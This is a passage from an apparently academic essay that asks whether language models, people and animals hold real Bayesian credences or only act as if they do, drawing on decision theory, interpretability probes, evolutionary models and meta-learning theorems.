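Now a forecast arrives that is twice as likely if the summer will be wet as if it will be dry. Both conditionalize, so Carla's credence in a wet summer rises from 0.5 to 2/3 and Dan's rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The investment's contributions are now about 6.67 and 2 for Carla, and 8 and 2.4 for Dan. All of Dan's values are 1.2 times Carla's, so the two still choose alike.

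A more extreme case shows how little we can learn about updating from an agent's choices. Another engineer, Eva, makes the same choices as the usual engineer but gives each of the four combinations of bearing and alarm a credence of 0.25. The last column shows how much consequences matter to her in each state, compared with how much they matter to the usual engineer.

| State | Usual credence | Eva's credence | How much consequences matter to Eva |
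|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, alarm | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Worn, silence | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Good, alarm | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Good, silence | 0.56 | 0.25 | 2.24 |

Eva conditionalizes, but she considers the alarm irrelevant to whether the bearing is worn, so her credence that it is worn stays at 0.50. Yet if a missed fault is twice as bad as a needless stop, she makes the same choices as the usual engineer, running the pump before the alarm and stopping it afterwards. After the alarm, she gives the possibility of a worn bearing a weight of 0.50 × 0.72 = 0.36 in her decisions, and that of a good one a weight of 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48. The ratio is 3 to 4, the same as the usual engineer's posterior odds. So choices alone can't show even that an agent's credence has changed.

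Eva's desires are bizarre, since she has no reason to care 28 times as much about what happens in one state as in another. A tester can sensibly ignore such agents, but doing so relies on an assumption about what systems want that their choices have not established. Yamin and colleagues made an assumption of this kind when they let the value of an act depend only on whether the patient was ill. The tester can also ask Eva for her credence, and if Eva is sincere, she will answer 0.50.

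By Elliott's standard, Eva differs from the usual engineer, because Eva's utilities depend on both the other woman's credences and her utilities. His argument therefore answers Zynda's example but makes Eva's example harder to dismiss.

### Are credences summaries of choice or causes of it?

On the choice-based view, which is common in economics, credences only summarize preferences. Savage defined what he called personal probability by preferences between acts. If this view is right, Eva and the usual engineer have the same credences, and the rule that utilities don't vary with the state is just a convention for choosing which numbers to write down. Any perfect as-if Bayesian would have credences by definition, even a machine that looked up every choice in a table. But it wouldn't follow that the belief claim is true of such a machine, because that claim requires internal states that represent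 how things are.

Most philosophers object that summaries of choice can't explain choice. An engineer stops the pump because she thinks the bearing may be worn, and that thought can't be the cause if it is only a pattern in what she does. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, accepts that we should explain choices by mental states, but still defends a choice-based reading of decision theory. If the quantities in a decision theory stand for mental states, the theory makes controversial claims about what causes a choice. She argues that these claims are wrong about much unreflective behaviour and many deliberate, rational choices. She thinks it is better to treat preferences as patterns of choice, and then infer an agent's more basic desires from those patterns. This only partially defends the view that credences are summaries, because it leaves room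 for real mental states behind the summaries.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue the opposite, that beliefs and preferences in economics are as real as the unobservable things in other sciences, such as electrons. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons are part of their best explanation of the tracks in detectors, but they don't define an electron as its track. If credences are real in the same way, there is a fact about whether an agent is like Eva, and evidence other than choices may help to establish it.

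The right reading may also depend on the purpose. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that treating credences as psychologically real is better for describing behaviour, but that we need the choice-based reading to say how people ought to choose. One possible reason is that, on the choice-based reading, advice to maximize expected utility is just advice to have preferences that obey the axioms, which can be defended one at a time. If credences are psychologically real, someone could obey every axiom while combining her credences and desires by some other rule, and she would need a further reason to change that rule.

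Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that Savage's theorem or any like it shows what credences are. A cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller who never gets tired without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes takes a blow to the head that gives him the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He goes on protecting Irene Adler, although he now wants to harm her and believes that his actions will keep her safe. The theorem would still assign him his old credences. A critic who says that no one could be in such a state is adding a psychological claim that isn't part of the theorem.

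Meacham and Weisberg think any such addition faces a dilemma. If the link between credences and preferences is a claim about real people, the evidence is against it. People give in to temptation when they know better, and many who are sure cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Beliefs affect fear, anger and memory as well as choice, so there is no reason to expect choice alone to determine them. If the link isn't open to evidence, they consider the result uninteresting. They prefer to start from the everyday notion of confidence and use psychology to refine it.

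The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek go further and argue that we shouldn't define degrees of belief in other terms. They imagine a monk who has given up all preferences but still thinks some things likelier than others. Bets and preferences can be evidence of someone's credences only if that person has preferences. The monk has none, so having a credence must be something else. They treat credence as a basic notion that a good theory of belief can use without defining it. This avoids the problems with representation theorems, but it gives a tester no rule for deciding whether an unfamiliar kind of system has credences.

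### Interpretationism

Interpretationists take a middle position. They hold that an agent has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a roughly rational agent who believes what it should, given its information and purposes. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person and must work out what she believes and wants. The interpreter should assign her credences and utilities on which her choices maximize expected utility, and should assume that she responds reasonably to evidence, for example by conditionalizing.

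That last assumption affects what a test of updating could find. An interpreter who looks for credences on which a person conditionalizes will often find some, since few patterns of belief change are incompatible with every choice of prior and likelihood. Part of the evidence that she updates rationally would then come from his method. He also can't apply the assumption until he knows what evidence she has and what her earlier conditional credences were, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*.

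Their main objection concerns the theorem that Lewis relied on. It belongs to a theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent prefers one proposition to another if she would welcome its truth more. Jeffrey's conditions are less demanding than Savage's, but in general they determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Suppose an employee called Karla gives probability 0.40 to being promoted, which has utility 1 for her, and 0.50 to finding fresh coffee at work, which has utility 0.1. An interpreter can multiply each proposition's probability by (1 + half its utility) and divide its utility by the same factor. Her preferences stay the same as long as every utility is above −2. But promotion now has probability 0.60 and fresh coffee 0.525, so the interpreter can't tell from her preferences which she considers more likely.

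Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, compared choosing between such interpretations to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison fails here, because changing the temperature scale never changes which of two rooms is warmer. Lewis thought that if any serious uncertainty remained, we hadn't yet found all the constraints on interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that existing theories avoid the uncertainty only by creating another problem. Some require preferences that neither ordinary nor ideally rational people have, and others require preferences that an interpreter couldn't discover from physical facts alone.

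The argument is aimed at interpretationists who think there is a definite fact about what Karla believes. Dennett could accept some indefiniteness, since he cared mainly about prediction and all the interpretations in the coffee example predict the same choices.

### Do credences make sense for language models?

These disputes are about people, whom we already regard as having beliefs. In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models have states that could be beliefs. They grant that a model may represent the world internally, but argue that a belief is a kind of representation that is defective if it is false. For example, someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it hasn't.

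A model trained only to predict text has internal states whose function is to predict text. If a popular error appears all over the internet, a state that helps the model repeat it is performing that function. Hofweber's team therefore concludes that such a model has no beliefs, even if its picture of the world happens to be accurate. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the states a new function. The researchers admit that human raters can reward only what the raters believe is true, and leave open exactly how close the connection to truth must be.

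On this account, whether a state is a belief depends partly on how it came about. Two models could then give identical outputs even though only one has beliefs, and a behavioural test could not show which one.

The same paper proposes a way to measure a model's credence from the probabilities of its next words. The tester asks whether a claim is true, and then calculates:

credence = P(the model assents) / [P(the model assents) + P(the model dissents)]

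Assent includes "yes", "sure", "indeed" and similar replies, and the formula leaves out replies that avoid the question. If a model asked about the bearing gives a total probability of 0.30 to assenting replies, 0.40 to dissenting replies and 0.30 to other replies, its credence is 0.30/0.70, or 3/7. The definition doesn't force a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so a model can turn out to be incoherent. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies.

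Hofweber and colleagues think models trained to be truthful ought to have coherent credences, because incoherent credences are less accurate than they could be. But they don't think the norm of conditionalization applies to language models yet, since it isn't clear what would count as a model's evidence. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, and a language model alone doesn't perceive anything. This 2024 argument looks weaker now, because models in the biochemical study chose experiments and then read the results. If a scientist who reads the same table has received evidence, the model seems to have received it too, unless a reader must also be able to perceive.

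### The case from coherent behaviour

Wilder takes a view close to Dennett's. He describes a range of agents. At one end is an agent whose response in one situation gives us no information about its response in another, so we can't usefully describe it as having beliefs. At the other end is a perfect Bayesian, whose behaviour we could predict entirely from its prior and utilities. Real systems fall in between. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a clock is predictable too. We have to be able to predict the system's behaviour by asking what a reasonable agent would believe and do in its position. Strong models come close enough to this standard on simple decision tasks that he thinks it useful to say they have beliefs.

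The best evidence for this view is a study by Smolin and Wilder, in which a single number per case predicted most of a strong model's answers. Because one number could in principle encode any behaviour, they required the model's tendency to choose an act to rise or fall steadily with the number. They tested models on screening for kidney disease, the results of social science experiments and the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. For the most capable models, the number put pairs of outputs in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions, as one would expect if the answers all depended on how likely the model considered one event.

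This is good evidence that strong models rank cases consistently by how likely an event is. It is weaker evidence about the size of their credences, because Smolin and Wilder set the scale by assuming that the models' stated probabilities are right on average about the hidden number. If a model always reported the square of its credence, they would mistake the squares for its credences. But if the model accepted the payoffs in its instructions, it would seem to act at the wrong thresholds. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed thresholds, so its reports and decisions roughly match in scale as well as order.

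*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) argues from similar evidence for a more modest claim, that the models it tested have a weak form of belief specific to the kind of decision. It draws on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something consists of stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, whatever the system is like inside. The researchers had models choose between two options described by four graded attributes, and fitted simple formulas to the choices. But such a formula shows how much weight a model gives each attribute, which is closer to what the model wants than to how likely it thinks something is.

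An interpreter must also decide what has the belief. Wilder mentions the network, the network with a particular system prompt, and the network with a whole conversation in its context. If two personas of one model behave as though they had different credences, the same outputs allow an interpreter to attribute either a coherent set of beliefs to each persona or one incoherent set to the network.

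### Why looking inside still requires behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that behaviour is a poor guide to what language models believe. A tester can tell a model that she will pay it for accurate forecasts, but it can't receive the money and may not care about it. When they wrote, models also did little besides produce text. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every part of a network, which they can't do with a person. So Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that helps determine the output. They list four requirements, which a state can meet to different degrees:

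- Accuracy: it mostly marks true claims as true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that a model that marks "the bearing is worn" as true marks the negation as false.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state does this for pumps, French history and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a system trained to predict words can't have beliefs. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people still track the truth on many subjects because it helps. This doesn't fully answer Hofweber's team, who accept that a model might track the truth as a means of predicting text but deny that this makes its states beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein judge whether a state is a belief by what it does in the system, while Hofweber's team also considers what the state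 is for.

None of the four requirements is directly about how a belief changes with evidence. A state could meet them all reasonably well and still move from 0.20 to 0.60 when the alarm goes off.

Researchers usually search for such states with a probe, a small program that learns to predict a label, such as "true" or "false", from a network's internal activity. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews the results. An early probe trained on positive statements failed on negated ones, so it hadn't found a general marker of truth. Later probes did better on new topics, but it is still unclear whether models use what the probes find. The altered activity in the models trained on flights is evidence that those models do, though only for one narrow task.

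Friedman and Duede think that probes also don't establish what kind of state they detect. A state that matches the label "true" might represent what experts generally say rather than what is true, because the two nearly always coincide. It might also be an acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. An engineer responsible for a hospital's pumps may treat a bearing as worn because a failure would be disastrous, although her credence that it is worn is only 0.20. Acceptances guide action, apply to many subjects and have to fit together to some extent, so they could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list.

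We can tell these states apart by seeing how they respond when the situation changes. Beliefs should follow the evidence, while acceptances also change with the stakes. Friedman and Duede compare studying isolated network components to studying an ostrich feather, which would never lead anyone to suspect that birds can fly. They recommend observing models across many conversations that vary in their instructions, requests, tools and amount of earlier text.

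They also suggest that researchers can largely set aside whether models have mental states, because they may be able to answer practical questions about trust and control directly from behaviour across contexts. That may be right, but the belief claim is about internal states, so testing it requires evidence about those states as well as behaviour. In the pump problem, a tester who had found an internal state that might represent the model's credence could raise the cost of a missed fault without changing the evidence, and then present the alarm without changing the cost. The model's decision might change in both cases, but a state that represents its credence should stay at 0.20 when only the cost changes and move to 3/7 when the alarm goes off.

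## Does natural selection favour Bayesian beliefs or only Bayesian behaviour?

An observer who can't look inside a system may still know how its behaviour came about. Animals are the best-studied case. Natural selection has shaped how they respond to evidence about food and danger. If an animal needed real degrees of belief to respond well, then responding well would be good evidence that it had them.

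Biologists describe animals in Bayesian terms. Suppose a third of the food patches in an area are good. When a bird lands in a patch, a biologist may give it a prior of 1/3 that the patch is good, lower this number as the bird finds little food, and predict when the bird will leave. She usually means only that the bird behaves as if it had these credences.

### The best response to a signal

In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, Okasha (2012) asks which way of responding to evidence leaves the most offspring. He imagines an animal looking for food where there may be a snake, a leopard or no predator. The table shows how many offspring it gains from each act, with the probability of each state in brackets.

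| Act | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

With no further information, the animal does best to stay put, which gives it 5 offspring on average, compared with 3.83 for climbing and 3.67 for fleeing. But before it acts, it receives a "safe" signal if there is no predator and an "unsafe" signal if there is one. The signal is always right, but doesn't show which predator is there.

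A policy is a function from signals to acts. With two signals and three acts there are nine policies, of which Okasha compares three. Under Ignore, the animal stays put whatever the signal. Under Maximin, it picks the act with the best worst case, so it flees when the signal is "unsafe", because fleeing always gains it at least 1. Under Bayes, it picks the act with the highest expected number of offspring given the signal, which after "unsafe" is climbing. The probability of a snake is then 2/3 and of a leopard 1/3, so climbing is worth 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, fleeing is worth 1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4/3, and staying put is worth nothing.

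| Policy | After "safe" | After "unsafe" | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Stay put | Stay put | 5 |
| Maximin | Stay put | Flee | 5.67 |
| Bayes | Stay put | Climb | 6.33 |

Okasha proves that no policy can do better than Bayes, for any finite number of states, signals and acts, even if the signals are unreliable. The proof depends on splitting up a policy's payoff by signal:

expected offspring = sum over signals of P(signal) × (expected offspring from the chosen act, given that signal)

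For the Bayes policy, this is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 8/3 = 6.33. The animal's act after one signal doesn't affect its payoff after another, so it gets the highest total by picking the best act for each signal separately. An animal that picks a worse act after any signal will have fewer offspring on average, because every signal sometimes occurs.

Brown (1976) and Maher (1992) made a similar argument about rational agents. They considered an agent who receives a signal, revises her credences by some rule, and maximizes expected utility using her new credences. She does best, as judged by her old credences, if the rule is conditionalization. Okasha shows that this is a special case of his result, which doesn't assume that the animal has credences or maximizes anything. Brown and Maher left open whether an agent could do better by combining another way of updating with another way of choosing. Okasha's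 proof rules this out, because any such combination produces some policy, and no policy does better than the Bayesian one.

After an "unsafe" signal, climbing is the best act whenever the probability of a snake is above 0.4. An animal that moved to a credence of 0.50 instead of the correct 2/3 would still climb and leave just as many offspring. In this habitat, selection can't favour correct updating over a moderate error.

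### A rule that needs no beliefs

An animal can also carry out the Bayes policy by following the rule "if safe, stay put; if unsafe, climb". It needs no credence about snakes, so it has nothing to update. Another animal might start with credences that match the real frequencies, conditionalize on the signal, and choose the act with the highest expected number of offspring. Selection acts on behaviour, and these two animals behave the same way.

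Okasha accepts this limit on his result. He thinks many simple animals respond flexibly to their surroundings without any belief-like representation. He also cites work by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues showing that simple rules of thumb can produce well-adapted behaviour. His argument gives some support to the as-if claim about animals, but not to the belief claim. Even that support assumes that selection produces the best policy, which it may not have done, because the right mutation may never have occurred.

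### When the habitat changes

The two animals can behave differently if the habitat changes. Suppose snakes and leopards swap frequencies, so that after an "unsafe" signal the probability of a snake is 1/3 and that of a leopard is 2/3. Climbing is now worth 4/3 and fleeing 5/3. The animal with the fixed rule will keep climbing, while one that learns how common each predator is can switch to fleeing.

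Switching gains the learner only 1/6 of an offspring on average, because fleeing is better by 1/3 of an offspring and the signal is "unsafe" only half the time. If the brain tissue and time needed for learning reduce its average number of offspring by more than that, selection will favour the fixed rule. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* makes the general point that the resources needed for attention, memory and planning limit how much intelligence selection can produce. If the change lasts for many generations, selection can also replace the fixed rule with a new one, because mutants that flee will leave more offspring. Learning is most useful when conditions change too fast for this.

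So changing conditions can favour animals that learn, but learning doesn't require beliefs about predators. An animal could keep a running average of how well climbing and fleeing have turned out after an "unsafe" signal, using injuries and narrow escapes as a stand-in for lost offspring. If it sometimes tried fleeing, it would eventually switch to fleeing too, without representing how common leopards are. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* argues that learning by reward is itself a selection process, acting on behaviour within a lifetime. This process can make individuals behave as if they were trying to reduce their uncertainty.

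An experimenter could look for a difference by letting the animal watch many leopards and few snakes from behind a barrier, where it can neither climb nor flee. At the next "unsafe" signal, an animal that has learned the new frequencies should flee, while one that learns only from the results of its own acts should still climb. Like the transfer test, this checks whether the animal can combine things it learned separately. But fleeing wouldn't prove that the animal had a credence, since it might follow a rule such as "flee if you have seen leopards lately".

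### Risks that strike everyone at once

In the proof, Okasha measures success by the expected number of offspring. This is the right measure if the population is large and each animal faces its own risks, because good and bad luck average out among animals with the same policy. It can be wrong when a single event, such as a harsh winter, affects all of them.

Jonathan Birch's review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* explains the problem with an example from the economist Arthur Robson. Animals of type A all have 9 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year, and good and bad years are equally common. Each animal of type B has 8 offspring or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. A rational individual would prefer A's gamble, because the bad result is the same and equally likely, and the good result is better. But type B animals average 4.5 offspring every year.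 Over one good year and one bad year, type B grows by a factor of 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, and type A by 9 × 1 = 9. Type B will therefore take over the population, although its members make what looks like the worse choice.

*The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory* (Lo and Zhang, 2021) studies how animals evolve to use evidence when they share risks in this way. In its main example, each individual builds a shelter by a river or on a plateau. Only those by the river have offspring if it is sunny, and only those on the plateau do if it rains.

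Suppose the probability of sun is 0.8. An individual maximizes its expected offspring by building at the river, but a family line that always does so dies out in the first rainy generation. A line grows fastest if each member builds at the river with probability 0.8. If members get information about the weather, this probability should equal the posterior probability of sun. For example, if sun and rain are equally likely and a forecast is right 80% of the time, 80% of members should build at the river after a forecast of sun and 20% after a forecast of rain.

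These proportions follow the posterior more closely than the choice to climb a tree does, because every posterior above 0.4 leads to climbing, while here each posterior produces a different split. Yet the individuals in the model can't reason at all. Each inherits a tendency to choose the river more or less often after each signal, and selection does the rest. Lo and Zhang therefore say that evolution produces the appearance of Bayesian inference, but not the reality. They also point out that selection itself has the form of Bayes' theorem:

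new share of a type = old share × its fitness / average fitness

Each type's old share of the population corresponds to the prior, and its fitness to the likelihood. The make-up of the population changes according to Bayes' theorem, but it isn't a belief that any animal holds.

Robson and the biologist John McNamara separately showed that shared risks can favour behaviour that violates expected utility theory. Okasha concludes that such risks could also favour non-Bayesian updating. He explains that the animals selection favours behave as if they maximized their expected number of offspring using distorted probabilities, which give less weight to conditions in which the whole population does well.

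The shelter example shows how large the distortion can be. When the probability of sun is 0.8, 80% of the winning type have offspring if it is sunny and 20% do if it rains. Dividing each state's probability by the share who have offspring gives 0.8/0.8 for sun and 0.2/0.2 for rain, so the distorted probabilities are equal. They are also equal after a forecast lowers the probability of sun to 0.2. An observer who assumed that these animals maximize expected offspring would conclude that their credence in sun was 0.5 whatever the forecast.

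Alan Grafen and Philip Curry reply by measuring an animal's success in each state relative to the population average. With 80% of the population by the river, an animal that builds there has 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the average number of offspring if it is sunny, and none if it rains. Its expected relative success is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. An animal on the plateau has 5 times the average if it rains, so its expected relative success is also 0.2 × 5 = 1. Neither choice is better, so an animal that conditionalized and maximized expected relative success would have no reason to change its behaviour.

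Okasha agrees that this rescues his argument in principle. But an animal's relative success depends on what the rest of the population does, and he doubts that animals can take this into account. He thinks they more likely aim for a large absolute number of offspring, although he would give up this view if biologists found that animals respond differently to shared and individual risks. People may treat the two kinds of risk differently to some extent. Birch describes Robson and Larry Samuelson's speculation that we worry more about epidemics and air accidents than about driving because risks we can't control tend to be shared.

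### Behaviour that only looks irrational

People and other animals often violate the rules of rational choice, which is puzzling if selection favours Bayesian behaviour. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses two explanations. One is that selection produces rules that work well in an animal's usual environment but sometimes fail in a laboratory. The other is that researchers have misjudged which behaviour is best because the setting they study leaves out something important.

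Eating time is easy to overlook. Suppose an animal searches for four minutes each time, finds a nut and a berry, and can take only one. The nut provides 11 units of energy and takes six minutes to crack. The berry provides 5 units and takes one minute to eat. The animal gains 1.1 units a minute by always taking the nut and 1.0 by always taking the berry, so it should prefer the nut.

Now suppose every second search turns up eggs instead, which provide 20 units and take one minute to eat. An animal that takes the nut whenever it can gains 31 units every 15 minutes, or about 2.1 a minute. One that takes the berry gains 25 units every 10 minutes, or 2.5 a minute. The animal should now prefer the berry, although neither the nut nor the berry has changed.

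An economist who knew only which foods the animal picked would call this reversal irrational. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, shows that animals can do best by violating two standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, from the University of Bristol, explains the result by differences in handling time. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007) identifies another cause: an option the animal doesn't choose now may still protect it against a run of bad luck later. Such animals are rational in the biological sense Kacelnik described, but not in the economic sense.

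The same caution applies to updating, because forgetting old evidence can be reasonable when conditions change, as it was for the coin whose bias changed. Lo and Zhang simulated changing environments over 30,000 generations, with individuals who predicted the next state by averaging the last few. In most environments, the individuals who did best used only the last one or two states. But the simulation allowed only simple averages, and a Bayesian who knew how the environment changed might have made better use of the older states.

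### Why representing things might pay

So far, nothing in the theory favours beliefs over rules that produce the same behaviour. Some philosophers argue that rules become inadequate as an animal's life gets more complicated. Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that the function of cognition is to help animals deal with complex environments. Kim Sterelny developed this idea in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), emphasizing that the things that matter to an animal often have no single reliable sign, partly because other animals deceive it.

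One of Sterelny's examples is the reed warbler, which has to recognize cuckoo eggs in its nest. The eggs look much like its own, so a rule based on appearance alone would often fail. The bird can do better by also considering whether it has laid any eggs yet this season and has seen a cuckoo nearby. An internal state that combined these clues would be closer than a single-clue reflex to a belief that the nest contains a cuckoo egg. But a more complicated rule could also combine them, so the example makes representation plausible without proving it.

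Spurrett (2018) makes a similar argument about value in *The Descent of Preferences*. He defines a preference as an internal state that represents how much an act or outcome is worth, not merely a pattern in an animal's choices. Animals have to choose between acts with very different costs and benefits, such as drinking at a dangerous waterhole and eating poor food in safety. An animal that represents these costs and benefits on a single scale can trade them off.

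Some animals manage without such a scale. A sea slug that is laying eggs releases a hormone that stops it from eating, so it doesn't need to represent the eggs as bad food to avoid eating them. Sterelny thinks most animals can also rely on a fixed order of priority among their drives, because signals from inside the body are usually reliable. Spurrett replies that the body is also hard to monitor. For example, sweeteners with no food value trigger the receptors for sugar, and parasites may interfere with internal signals. A fixed order is also wasteful, because an animal that always puts safety first will give up a large meal to avoid a tiny risk.

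There is some evidence that brains represent value. Spurrett describes experiments in which monkeys chose between rewards by looking at one of two targets. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, the activity of neurons that help direct eye movements varied with how much reward each target was likely to bring.

Spurrett also argues that animals can't learn by reward without representing value, because they have to compare the reward they expected with the one they received. If he is right, the animal that switched from climbing to fleeing by trial and error represents how much each act is worth, but not how common leopards are. It could give fleeing the same value of 5/3 if leopards were rarer and fleeing from them brought greater benefits. Spurrett's argument therefore doesn't show that the animal has a credence about predators.

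Separate credences are most useful when one fact affects many decisions. Suppose the balance between leopards and snakes also affects where the animal should sleep, when it should drink and whether it should leave its young alone. If it learns that leopards have become common, it can change all these habits at once. An animal that learns only the value of each act has to discover each change by trial and error, at some risk to its life. Accuracy also matters more when there are many decisions. A credence of 0.50 works as well as 2/3 when the only question is whether to climb, but it leads to the wrong choice in any decision where the best act changes at a credence of 0.60.

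### Selection among ways of representing a decision

*Smart Representations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2017) simulates competition between ways of making decisions across many situations, whereas the usual models of evolution compare behaviours in one fixed situation. Each way of making decisions combines a measure of how good outcomes are, a kind of belief, and a rule for choosing. In the main simulation, the measure is either the number of offspring or regret, which is how far an outcome falls short of the best the individual could have achieved given the other player's move. The belief is either precise, giving every move by the other player the same probability, or completely imprecise, allowing any probabilities. The rule is always to pick the act with the best worst-case expected value, which is just the highest expected value when the belief is precise.

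Suppose two players each have one offspring if both choose the first act, two if both choose the second, and none if their choices differ. A player with an imprecise belief who judges each act by the fewest offspring it could give her finds them equally good, since either could leave her with none. If she judges each act by its greatest possible regret, she picks the second, because the first could leave her with two fewer offspring than the other act would have given her, and the second with only one fewer.

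Galeazzi and Franke ran 100,000 random games with two acts each. Players with imprecise beliefs had an average fitness of about 6.66 when they chose by regret, but only about 6.49 when they chose by offspring. Selection can therefore favour an animal whose internal measure of value differs from its real reproductive success. This counts against one assumption in Okasha's sketch of how a Bayesian animal might evolve, namely that selection gives animals desires that match their expected number of offspring.

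Players with precise beliefs scored about 6.66 whether their measure was regret or offspring, because the two measures always lead to the same choice when the belief is precise. If selection acted only on behaviour, it shouldn't favour either type. But when Galeazzi and Franke added rare mutations that could change a player's measure or belief separately, the population settled at about 40% players with regret and precise beliefs, and 29% with offspring and precise beliefs. This happened because some descendants of each type mutate to have imprecise beliefs, and in these games those descendants still do well if they use regret but do badly if they use offspring.

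This result weakens the claim that selection can't favour one mechanism over another when both produce the same behaviour. It doesn't show that selection favours having representations, because every player in the simulation has them. It also doesn't show that selection favours conditionalization, because the players never learn from evidence.

The same reasoning could apply to the animal with the fixed rule and the one with credences. A mutation that changed "climb" to "stay put" in the fixed rule would leave the animal with 4/3 fewer offspring on average. In the other animal, a mutation that lowered its credence in a snake after an "unsafe" signal from 2/3 to 1/2 would make no difference, because the animal would still climb. But if it also used that credence to decide where to sleep and when to drink, a larger error would make several decisions worse at once. Which animal's descendants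 did better would depend on how often mutations of each size occur.

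## Does training for good performance force a system to form beliefs?

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs score well. As in natural selection, two internal processes that produce the same outputs are rewarded equally. But researchers know exactly which score they used, whereas biologists have to guess what selection rewarded. Knowing the score has allowed researchers to prove theorems about what a high-scoring system must be like.

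### Why predicting well means predicting like a Bayesian

A language model first learns by predicting text. For each word it receives a penalty called the log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 2 bits when p is 0.25. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a predictor does best on average by giving each outcome its true probability.

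Suppose the training data are coin flips instead of text. Half of the sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.25 and half from one that lands heads with probability 0.75, and nothing shows which coin produced which sequence. After one head, the posterior probability of the second coin is 0.75, so a Bayesian gives another head a probability of:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

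Counting sequences gives the same answer. Of 1,600 sequences, 800 start with a head, and 500 of those have a second head. A network that gives heads a probability of 0.625 after a first head has an average loss of 0.954 bits on the second flip, compared with 1 bit if it predicts 0.5 and 1.009 bits if it predicts 0.75. Assuming after one head that the coin is the second one is therefore slightly worse than ignoring the first flip.

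Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, developed this argument for tasks in general. If each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen task, the best predictor is a Bayesian whose prior for each task equals its share of the training data. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a short proof. Let B be the Bayesian's probability for a whole sequence and N the network's. Then:

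expected extra loss of the network = sum over sequences of B × log₂(B / N)

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the network matches the Bayesian on every sequence that can occur. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) add in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that Bayesian behaviour is a fixed point of such training, so a network that reaches it tends to stay there.

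*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that the trained network adapts to a new coin through changes in its internal activity, while its weights stay fixed. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts it well must infer these from the text so far. They proposed that this is how models learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

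Ortega and colleagues say such systems behave as if they had a probabilistic model. They also argue that the network's memory keeps a running summary of everything in the evidence that matters for prediction. For a coin, that summary could be the numbers of heads and tails. Good predictions alone don't establish this, because a network could also reach 0.625 by storing how often a second head followed a first.

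### What the log-loss argument leaves out

The argument holds only if some setting of the weights would reproduce the Bayesian's predictions and training finds that setting. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* says it is far from clear in advance that real networks meet either condition.

Even successful training does little to correct predictions for rare sequences. Only about one training sequence in 200,000 starts with 40 heads. A network that gave heads a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.75 after such a start would raise its average loss on the next flip by about a millionth of a bit. The network's prior also comes from the training data. If the network were shown flips from a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, it would never give heads a probability above 0.75, because its prior rules out such a coin.

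Language models have a more basic limit, because their training data record what people write. Suppose that 60% of the writers who discuss the pump problem give the answer as 90%, confusing the probability of an alarm given a worn bearing with the probability of a worn bearing given an alarm. The other 40% correctly write 43%. The best predictor of this text gives "90%" a probability of 0.6, and should shift towards "43%" if earlier sentences suggest that the writer is a statistician. Its predictions about the writer are Bayesian, but without such evidence its most likely answer about the pump is wrong.

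Companies train their assistants further, with human ratings or with rewards for correct answers, and the log-loss argument doesn't generally cover this stage. Suppose the coin network now has to name the next flip and earns a point if it is right. After one head, if it says "heads" with probability p, it expects to earn:

0.625p + 0.375(1 − p)

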